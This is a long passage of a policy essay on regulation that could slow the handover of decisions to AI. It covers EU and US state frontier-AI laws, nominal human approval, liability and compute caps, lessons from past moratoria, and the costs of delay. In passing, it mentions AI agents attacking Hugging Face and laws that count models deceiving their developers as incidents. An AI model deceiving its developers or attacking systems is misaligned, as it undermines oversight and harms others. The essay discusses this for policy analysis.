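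Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected little further agreement for now. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that even for the hotline, each government first needs domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, so that it can warn the other about them.

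## Which regulation slows the handover of decisions to AI

The United States and China have not agreed on any limits to AI development, but the European Union and three American states have laws on the most capable models. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to prevent sudden disasters. Far fewer rules deal with the slower danger that people will hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back.

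### Laws on the most capable models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk once training takes more than 10^25 operations.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. Illinois is the first state to require an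 annual independent audit, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

| Law | When it applies | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn |
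| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Civil action by the state's attorney general |

The state laws could reduce the risk of catastrophe mainly by giving officials earlier warning. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and requires it to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from models it uses internally. These summaries are useful because a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. But the definition of an incident covers only deaths,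 injuries, very large losses, and models that deceive their developers in ways that materially raise the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so it might not have qualified unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

The laws also make a company's promises enforceable. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer chooses the framework's risk thresholds and can change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days. A first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that has to pay it. The legislature originally set the maximum fines ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the state weakened the bill after pressure from the technology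 industry.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, defends such transparency laws as the right policy for 2025 but no longer thinks they are enough. He wants something like aviation regulation, with compulsory outside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block models that fail. He also warns that a fixed list of requirements can take up nearly all of a company's compliance work while missing the biggest dangers. He says Anthropic has repeatedly seen this with its own voluntary rules.

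### Federal law and pre-emption

Congress has passed no comparable law, and the Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development at all. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes, so the three states' laws still stand.

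The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have required audits every six months and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI. That is twice as long as Gan's 18-month climb, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

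Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and to add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On party lines, they could pass a bill in the House but couldn't override a veto.

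Even a strong version of the bill would probably do little about gradual disempowerment. New York and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The earlier federal draft used similar thresholds. A slow handover involves no such incident, so a developer could comply fully while its customers replaced their managers, caseworkers and tax officials with its models. These laws may raise the chance of getting through the transition, but they do little to reduce the yearly hazard afterwards.

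### When human approval becomes a formality

The most direct way to slow the handover is to require a person to make or approve certain decisions. In 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. EU data protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, to refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

Suppose a law requires an official to approve every AI recommendation to refuse someone a welfare benefit. An agency has 20 reviewers, who each spend six hours a day on cases. At first they review 480 refusals a day, which gives them 15 minutes for each. Then the AI makes it easier to reassess claims more often, so refusals increase, but the agency hires no more reviewers.

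In this example, 4 per cent of the refusals are wrong, and a reviewer who spends t minutes on a wrong refusal notices the mistake with probability 1 − e^(−t/5). Reviewers overrule the AI only when they notice a mistake. Both figures are invented.

| Refusals a day | Time per case | Mistakes caught | Rate of overruling | Mistakes approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 15 minutes | 95% | 3.8% | 1 |
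| 4,800 | 90 seconds | 26% | 1.0% | 142 |
| 48,000 | 9 seconds | 3% | 0.1% | 1,863 |

The agency obeys the law in every row because a human approves each refusal, but by the last row the humans have almost no effect on the outcome.

An inspector could spot hurried reviews from the time spent per case, but the rate of overruling is harder to interpret. A rate of 1 per cent might mean that hurried reviewers miss most mistakes, or that careful reviewers are checking an AI that rarely makes any. To find out which, the inspector can plant cases with known mistakes, as airport security software projects images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to test the screeners. If reviewers catch 26 per cent of the planted mistakes and overrule 1.04 per cent of the AI's real refusals, the AI is wrong in about 1.04/0.26, or 4 per cent, of those refusals. This estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are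 about as hard to notice as real ones.

Real organisations have come close to the last row. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Fairly simple software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed them off in batches. Cigna disputed the account. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, partly because they lacked time and feared having to justify themselves to their supervisors.

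In 2022, Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look more legitimate than they are. He would require an agency to show that its oversight works before using an algorithm.

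Other evidence is more encouraging. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault made software show staff some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had often heard the caller's story and could look at other records, so they had some basis for disagreeing. A reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary might have no such basis, even after spending 15 minutes on a case.

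Courts can also treat a decision as automated even if a person signed it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A law could go further and limit the number of cases per reviewer. In the example, the agency would then need 200 reviewers for 4,800 refusals a day. This would be expensive, but the agency would again depend on many people who could refuse to carry out an abusive policy. A long-term pessimist may value that dependence more than the mistakes the reviewers catch. However, the reviewers would still judge only individual cases and have no say over the criteria.

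### Whether a rule survives competition

A bank that pays for careful review has higher costs than rivals that don't. If the law covers every bank that lends to local people, none of them gains by skipping the review, wherever it is based. Rules about hiring, lending and benefits therefore withstand competition better than rules about weapons or export industries, where the rivals are abroad. Local rules can still give way to lobbying. Colorado had one of the broadest American laws on AI in such decisions, but in May it replaced that law with one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original.

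Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to limit AI's influence, including mandatory human oversight, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and if only some countries accept that loss, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

A simple calculation supports the worry about evasion. Suppose that breaking a rule is worth $1 million a year to a company and the expected fine is $10 million. If the gain doubles every year as AI improves, the fine stops deterring the company after about 3.3 years. Making the fine ten times larger adds only 3.3 more years. A penalty that grows with the gain, or the loss of a licence to operate, would deter for much longer.

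When countries compete, a country can keep a rule for a long time without the others adopting it, provided the rule slows its growth only slightly. In the earlier example, a growth penalty of 3 per cent a year cut the careful countries' share of the world's resources from 90 to 31 per cent in a century. With a penalty of 0.3 per cent a year, they would still have 87 per cent.

Denying legal personhood to AI is one of the rules with few drawbacks for the places that adopt them, because humans can still own companies that AI runs. Idaho and Utah have already done it. If another country recognised AI as a legal person, businesses might register there, as shipowners register ships in countries with lax rules, but other countries could refuse to recognise the arrangement. The rule helps owners keep the right to replace an AI, but it doesn't ensure that they understand what it is doing or want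 to replace it.

Taxes are harder for one country to impose, because data centres can move, although a tax on sales to local customers would be harder to escape. How the government spends the money also matters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest subsidising human participation in important sectors as well as redistributing income. If an employee costs $60,000 a year and an AI that does the same job costs $30,000, a subsidy of $30,000 removes the employer's saving. If the AI's cost falls to $3,000, the subsidy has to rise to $57,000, but it never has to exceed $60,000, which a much richer economy could afford. Amodei proposes something similar on a smaller scale, with tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs and insurance for workers who move to lower-paid jobs. He presents this partly as a way to buy time.

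Workers in subsidised jobs keep an income and perhaps a sense of purpose, but they lose most of their leverage, because a strike has little force if an AI could take over the work immediately. Giving everyone a stake in AI companies may not protect people for long either when the economy is changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

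Other proposals would strengthen people instead of holding AI back, so they put a country at less of a disadvantage and could even make it more competitive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, requirements that people can understand what AI produces, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. However, a citizen who relies on a delegate to follow politics has still handed over some decisions. Amodei would give anyone facing action by the government access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

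### Liability and caps on capability

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent the situation in which people are most replaceable. He defines the dangerous kind of AI as one that combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (competence across many fields) and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these properties, such as a chess program, can be safe enough. A system that combines all three at or above the level of top human experts can replace a person entirely.

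His proposal starts with measuring and reporting the computing power that developers use. Governments would then set hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, so that systems become neither too powerful nor too fast. Security features built into the specialised chips, which few companies make, could enforce the caps. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they hadn't been careless, while developers of more limited systems would get some protection from it. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive safety guarantees before anyone could develop or release them.

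Liability can make developers more careful, but only about harm that somebody can sue over. A patient injured by a bad diagnosis can bring a case, but it is hard to see who could sue over voters' gradual loss of influence over their government, or how a court would work out the damages. A catastrophe might also cost far more than the developer could pay. American policy may move towards less liability. The White House wants to stop states from penalising developers when other people misuse their products, according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). As introduced, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which is separate from the state's new safety law, would have protected developers who published safety plans from liability for critical harm, unless they caused it intentionally or recklessly.

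The caps would affect the long run more directly, since they would preserve human roles that only a general and autonomous system could fill. A company could still replace its accountants with one narrow system and its drivers with another, and Aguirre expects people to combine narrow tools into larger systems under human oversight. If that oversight became a formality, the combined systems might come close to what he wants to prevent. A country that imposed the caps on its own would also fall behind quickly, so lasting caps need an international agreement, as Aguirre accepts. The cap on running AI would also give human reviewers more time, because it would slow the systems they review.

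### Whether regulation concentrates power

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a post on his blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak warns that measures against one danger can worsen another. Restricting access to powerful AI may prevent misuse, but it also leaves that AI in fewer hands. He is wary of anything that reduces competition between AI providers, and he favors narrow safety rules aimed at measurable risks. He notes that a pause might entrench today's leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that already had nuclear weapons.

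This objection is weak against the American state laws. Their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so if anything they give new companies a small advantage. The objection is stronger against a power to block releases. If the government stops a company from selling a model but lets it use the model internally, the strongest AI stays with that company and perhaps the security services. Barak describes a scenario in which a frightened government does roughly this, and the public never sees the best systems. A regulator should therefore restrict dangerous internal use at least as strictly as release. Amodei accepts part of the worry, since he wants checks on both companies and governments.

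The usual reply is that unregulated competition drives the handover. Both sides can be right, since they are talking about different markets. Competition between companies that sell AI gives customers a choice and makes it harder for one supplier to dominate. Competition between companies that use AI pushes them to replace their staff. Requiring every employer to have a person decide on dismissals restrains competition between users of AI without restraining competition between sellers. Licensing a handful of developers restrains competition between sellers but not between users. Barak's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer rules on the use of AI where they are enough.

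### Which rules change the long-run trend

A rule changes the trend only if it still works after AI has become much better and people have become much less necessary. The entries in the table are judgements on that basis, since nobody has measured the rules' effects.

| Rule | If others don't adopt it | Effect on the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports and audits | Survives, because it costs little | Almost none, though it may lower the risk of a catastrophe |
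| Human approval without limits on workload | Survives, because it costs little | Almost none once volume grows |
| Human approval with enough time and independent information | Works for local services, but is costly where rivals are abroad | Slows it |
| Job subsidies and taxes on AI revenue | Affordable in a rich country, but capital may leave | Slows it |
| Strict liability | Developers may move or leave the market | Slows the riskiest uses |
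| No legal personhood for AI | Survives, with some evasion | Helps prevent one way of making it permanent |
| Caps on autonomous, general and highly intelligent AI | Fails if one country acts alone | Could change the trend while an international agreement holds |
| Human police and soldiers at home | Survives | Could change the trend |

The last row comes from Amodei's proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons within a country while allowing them for defence against foreign enemies. Such a ban does little to weaken a country against its rivals, because an army doesn't need autonomous weapons against its own citizens to deter an invasion. The ban would also be hard to remove by force, because the government would still need human police to enforce its orders. A government that had already automated its police could repeal almost any other rule in the table.

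## What earlier moratoria left behind

A temporary measure is worth much more if it leaves something lasting behind. Scientists and governments have halted risky technologies before. Some halts led to rules that lasted for decades, while others ended with people resuming the same work. For five well-known cases, we can ask whether the halt changed people's incentives, produced knowledge or institutions, or only delayed the technology.

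### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg postponed part of one of his own experiments (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). That part would have put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a species of bacterium that lives in the human gut.

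In July 1974 Berg and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The moratorium lasted seven months. It had no legal force, but Berg (2004), in an essay also called *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that every laboratory observed it.

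During those months the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, set up an advisory committee, and three groups of scientists drafted reports on the hazards. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. On the last evening, lawyers warned them about liability and suggested that the labour secretary might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to settle the rules themselves. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly that "the pause is over" and that work should resume with safeguards.

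The NIH committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the next day. Full guidelines followed in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they matched precautions to experiments. The strictest laboratories needed airlocks and showers. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules, and it didn't relax them substantially until the end of 1978. Congress debated laws on the subject but passed none.

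The halt produced little knowledge, and Berg concedes that the conference had few data to go on. Researchers learned most afterwards, by doing the experiments under the rules and finding that the dangers were minimal. The guidelines could be amended, so the NIH could loosen them as this evidence came in. This is an attractive model for AI, but it works only if people can still learn from the first serious mistake after it happens.

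Berg organised the moratorium and Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued the guidelines, so both had reason to think well of the process. Fredrickson at least refuses to judge the conference by whether the feared accidents happened, since nobody there could have known that they wouldn't.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Public fear of radioactive fallout grew, and in March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The Americans and British agreed to stop too, after experts from both sides reported that 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests. All three countries hurried through extra tests in September and October.

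The moratorium covered every kind of test and lasted from November 1958 to September 1961. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The three powers spent the time negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva. They disagreed mainly about inspections, because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Throughout the moratorium, the American and Soviet militaries pressed to resume testing.

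The Soviet Union resumed testing first, during a crisis over Berlin. It carried out three tests within days, which suggests that it had been preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States followed in mid-September, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. At the average rate of 1953 to 1958, there would have been about 160 tests in the 50 months from November 1958 to the end of 1962. The comparison is rough because the earlier count leaves out underground tests, but the surge apparently more than made up for the halt.

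In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces its text to an American and British draft of August 1962. By then the Americans had reduced their demand from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, while the Soviets had offered two or three and then withdrawn the offer. Leaving underground tests out of the ban avoided the dispute over inspections, since countries could detect the other kinds of test from a distance.

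The limited test ban greatly reduced fallout, although France and China went on testing in the atmosphere for years. The ban did much less to slow the arms race. The Pentagon began planning more powerful underground tests the same month the treaty was signed. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* lists 2,048 tests up to September 1996, about 1,500 of them underground.

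It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed to the treaty. The United States first proposed a limited ban in 1959, while testing had stopped, and the negotiators spent those years learning what they could verify. But the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected the idea until 1963, and the fright of the Cuban missile crisis seems to have mattered at least as much.

Countries adopted a ban on all nuclear tests in 1996, but it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Even so, there have been fewer than 12 tests in the past three decades. A limit can evidently last a long time without being legally binding, though the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

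### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial experiments make a virus more infectious or more deadly in order to study it. In 2011 two laboratories created versions of bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. After several accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

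The government imposed this pause on its own grant-holders, so it did not bind foreign or privately funded laboratories. It lasted a little over three years, although the NIH exempted some projects. During that time, a federal advisory board held hearings, and consultants wrote a long assessment of the risks and benefits.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, on the day the health department published a new review process. Before funding an experiment likely to create a more dangerous pathogen, officials had to weigh its risks against its benefits. Critics complained that the review was secretive and covered too little, and only a handful of projects went through it in its first years. The government wrote a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for another policy.

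The pause left an institution behind, but it was weak. After ten years of review, scientists still disagreed about how dangerous the experiments were and whether they were worth doing, and each administration could rewrite the rules without asking Congress.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries only to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by about the end of the century. Twenty-four countries and the European Community initially signed the treaty, and every country has since joined.

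The parties to the Montreal Protocol kept tightening it. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money from a common fund to help them switch. Expert panels reported regularly on the science and on possible replacements, and the parties could vote to speed up existing cuts without every country having to ratify a new treaty.

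The Protocol also changed companies' incentives. It restricted trade with countries outside it, so leaving meant losing customers. Once producers expected the CFC market to disappear, they had a reason to develop substitutes, and those who succeeded had a reason to want stricter rules. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed controls for years but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

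There was some cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one CFC had risen, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and most of it should return to its 1980 condition by the middle of this century.

### The 2023 open letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted developers to use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the companies did not stop quickly. Thousands of people signed, including prominent AI researchers and Elon Musk.

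No leading company agreed to it, so the pause never began. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Even full compliance with the letter might have caused almost no delay. Alexander writes that most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. *Pause For Thought* also describes a debate later that year whose organisers couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. He calls the letter a compromise that nobody really supported, though people signed it to back one or another of the positions it combined.

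The letter drew attention to the subject. Later in 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety and founded an institute to test models. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed people on their own, so it is hard to credit the letter with much of this. The company pauses of 2026 followed incidents and internal safety concerns, and nobody has shown that the letter made them more likely.

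### What changed besides the date

| Case | Did incentives change? | What knowledge or institutions came of it? | What happened to the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Somewhat, since laboratories could lose NIH funding | An advisory committee and detailed guidelines that could change with the evidence | It resumed under rules, which the NIH later relaxed |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Hardly, since both militaries still wanted to test | Experience with detection, and a proposal for a limited ban | It surged, then moved underground after the 1963 treaty |
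| Gain-of-function pause | Slightly, for federally funded research | A risk assessment and a review process | It resumed under review, until a new suspension in 2025 |
| Montreal Protocol | Strongly, through trade rules and the market for substitutes | Expert panels, a fund and a way to tighten the cuts | It nearly ended |
| AI letter | No | Publicity, and perhaps some support for later institutions | It continued |

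The nuclear test moratorium came closest to being only a delay. Apart from the gradual phase-out of CFCs, it was also the longest temporary halt that applied to all its participants, so length alone doesn't explain a halt's lasting effects. Seven months were enough for the biologists because they had decided at the start how to use the time.

Matthew Barnett, who fears that an AI pause might never end, cites the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a supposedly temporary moratorium that became permanent. But the temporary moratorium collapsed, and the permanent ban came two years later from a separate, narrower agreement.

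### Why some limits last

The Montreal Protocol lasted partly because substitutes for the banned chemicals let people keep their refrigerators. Similarly, the 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing, so the nuclear powers could go on developing weapons. This shows a risk in relying on substitutes, which is that a limit may survive because it doesn't address the main danger. A ban on the largest AI training runs might survive in the same way while companies got equally capable systems by other routes. Narrow systems could replace general ones for many tasks, as Aguirre hopes, but some buyers want a system that can take over a person's whole job, and there is no safer substitute for that.

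Moratoria also work better when few actors can do the dangerous thing. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, three countries could end most nuclear testing, and one agency paid for most American research on recombinant DNA. Frontier AI is similar for now, because it comes from a few companies and relies on what Carlsmith calls "a very specific supply chain" for chips. Better algorithms would gradually allow more developers to build it.

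In the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty, governments banned the tests they could detect and left out those they couldn't. The treaty against biological weapons came into effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the meeting, which individual scientists organised, with the treaty, which states organised. Unlike the test ban, the biological weapons treaty covered work that was hard to detect. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining it. In AI, outsiders could count large training runs much as they count atmospheric nuclear tests, but research on algorithms is closer to a weapons programme hidden in ordinary laboratories.

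AI compares worst with earlier cases on agreement about the danger. By the late 1980s most governments accepted that CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and fallout from nuclear tests had been found in milk. Experts on AI still disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all, much as virologists disagree about gain-of-function research. David Manheim, a policy researcher who took part in the 2023 debate, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values, so evidence about particular systems could bring the two sides closer. That may be too hopeful in the case of long-term pessimism, because the decisive evidence might come only after people had lost the power to act on it.

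Finally, the biologists had a rule ready to replace their pause. The NIH had created its committee four months before the conference, so it could adopt interim rules the day after the pause ended. No such rule was ready to replace the test moratorium when the talks stalled. AI companies have resumed work under their own safeguards after the pauses of 2026. Amodei and others have drafted rules that could follow a longer halt, but no government has adopted them. The United States and China have not agreed on anything to replace a joint pause.

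AI therefore meets the condition about few producers fairly well for now, and partly meets the one about checking. It does poorly on the other three. Governments could prepare a successor rule whenever they chose, but they would find it harder to bring about scientific agreement or good substitutes.

### Whether the comparison is a fair one

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance and law, thinks people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) notes that states considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons meant to spread "death dust". The United States ended its Vietnam-era weather-control programmes under treaties, and Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was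 never built. In a comment about the project, Maas said he had listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further study.

His explanation is that people forget the weapons that nobody built. Suppose that 100 attempts at restraint include 50 successes and 50 failures, and that historians notice 90 per cent of the failures but only 30 per cent of the successes. They will know of 45 failures and 15 successes, and will conclude that restraint works a quarter of the time instead of half. These percentages are invented, but the bias is plausible.

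A list of successes is biased because it leaves out the technologies that went ahead. Some entries may also not be cases of restraint. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on a version of the essay, thinks battery limitations are a much more likely reason, since the energy batteries store per unit of weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Governments may also have dropped some weapons because they were useless or too expensive. Maas accepts that this explains certain cases, but he thinks fear of the risks, treaty commitments and public pressure explain others.

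He is also careful about AI, because he thinks unilateral restraint has been easier when a technology needed a long, uncertain programme with nothing to sell along the way, or when a single institution controlled the work. AI companies can sell each new model, and several of them compete.

Berg wrote in 2004 that the model he had helped make work at Asilomar would probably fail for stem cells, gene therapy and modified crops, because those disputes involved economic interests and nearly irreconcilable ethical views. In 1975 the scientists had reached agreement before a settled opposition could form. He wasn't discussing AI, but his reasons apply to it, since large companies and their investors already depend on continued progress. As with recombinant DNA, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people doing the work, a feature of the earlier case that Berg thought important.

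In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe argued that the spread of nuclear weapons showed a pause on AI to be impossible, while Manheim pointed to the arms treaties that worked and to the countries that never built a bomb. Manheim later said Monroe had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had claimed, though not that it was hopeless. This history can support either side because the number of nuclear states stayed limited, but the first two had a long arms race.

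Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions. The Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them, so it can't show which ones were necessary. People still discuss these five because they were dramatic or successful, and a sample of forgotten moratoria might look different. The comparison is more useful for suggesting what to prepare during a pause than for estimating how likely a pause is to work.

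AI is harder to restrain than the technologies in the other four cases, partly because none of them had comparable commercial value when the restraint began. There was no gene-splicing industry to object in 1974, and CFCs, although profitable, were a small part of their makers' business.

The second difference is that none of these technologies sped up its own development. The NIH guidelines came 17 months after Asilomar, and the Montreal Protocol was first tightened nearly three years after it was signed. CFCs worked the same way throughout that time. Gan's full-speed climb takes only 18 months, so a treaty that started weak and improved at the Montreal Protocol's pace would first be strengthened more than a year too late.

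The ozone layer is still the best of the five precedents for the slower danger of gradual disempowerment. The harm built up over decades, no single company caused it, and countries acted before most people had noticed any effect on their own lives. They could do so because scientists could measure the ozone above Antarctica and show that it was disappearing. There is no agreed equivalent yet for measuring human influence, although Kulveit and colleagues have suggested some places to start.

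## Weighing the costs of delay against long-run risk

Delaying AI postpones its benefits along with its dangers. If AI would cure diseases that kill people now, some people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. How much this matters depends on whose interests count and over what period. A ten-year pause can easily seem too harmful to someone who cares only about people alive today, but it may seem a minor loss to someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

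### A break-even for people alive now

Suppose AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, unless it killed everyone. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, so about 0.76 per cent of people would die during a one-year delay. For people alive now, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by at least about 0.76 percentage points.

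The exact figure is a little lower, because AI would have saved the people who die in the meantime only if it turned out to be safe. If a share m of people die during the delay, and the risk without a delay is P, the risk has to fall by at least

m(1 − P)/(1 − m).

For a one-year delay, that is 0.69 percentage points if P is 10 per cent, 0.38 if P is 50 per cent and 0.19 if P is 75 per cent.

AI is very unlikely to end all death at once. New treatments would need trials and factories, but this changes the result little, because delaying AI by a year would also delay the treatments by a year. The result changes more if AI could prevent only some deaths. If it prevented half, a year's delay would lead to 31 million preventable deaths, and the break-even at a low P would fall from 0.76 points to 0.38.

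This still assumes that the people AI saves would live indefinitely. If they gained 20 years each instead, a year's delay would mean 620 million fewer years of life. People now have about 40 years left on average, or 50 with AI's help, so killing everyone would take away about 410 billion years. The break-even is then only 0.15 percentage points. However, a delay also postpones improvements in the lives of people who aren't dying. If AI would make every year of life a tenth better, the break-even roughly doubles, to 0.33 points.

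All these figures are small compared with the reduction in risk that some people expect from a pause. In Gan's example, a one-year pause cut the risk by 35 points. Lifland thinks Anthropic's postponement of a pretraining run will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. Even if AI would end all death, that delay would have to cut the risk by only about 0.005 points to be worthwhile.

But the benefits of a pause can't outweigh its harms if there is little risk to remove. Barnett gives the example of a ten-year pause that lowers the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. About 680 million people, roughly 8 per cent of the present population, would die during those ten years. If AI would have saved most of them, the pause would be far worse for people alive now than the risk it removed.

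### Bostrom's timing models

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works through this kind of calculation in much more detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and says that other views need their own analysis.

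His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as

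(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

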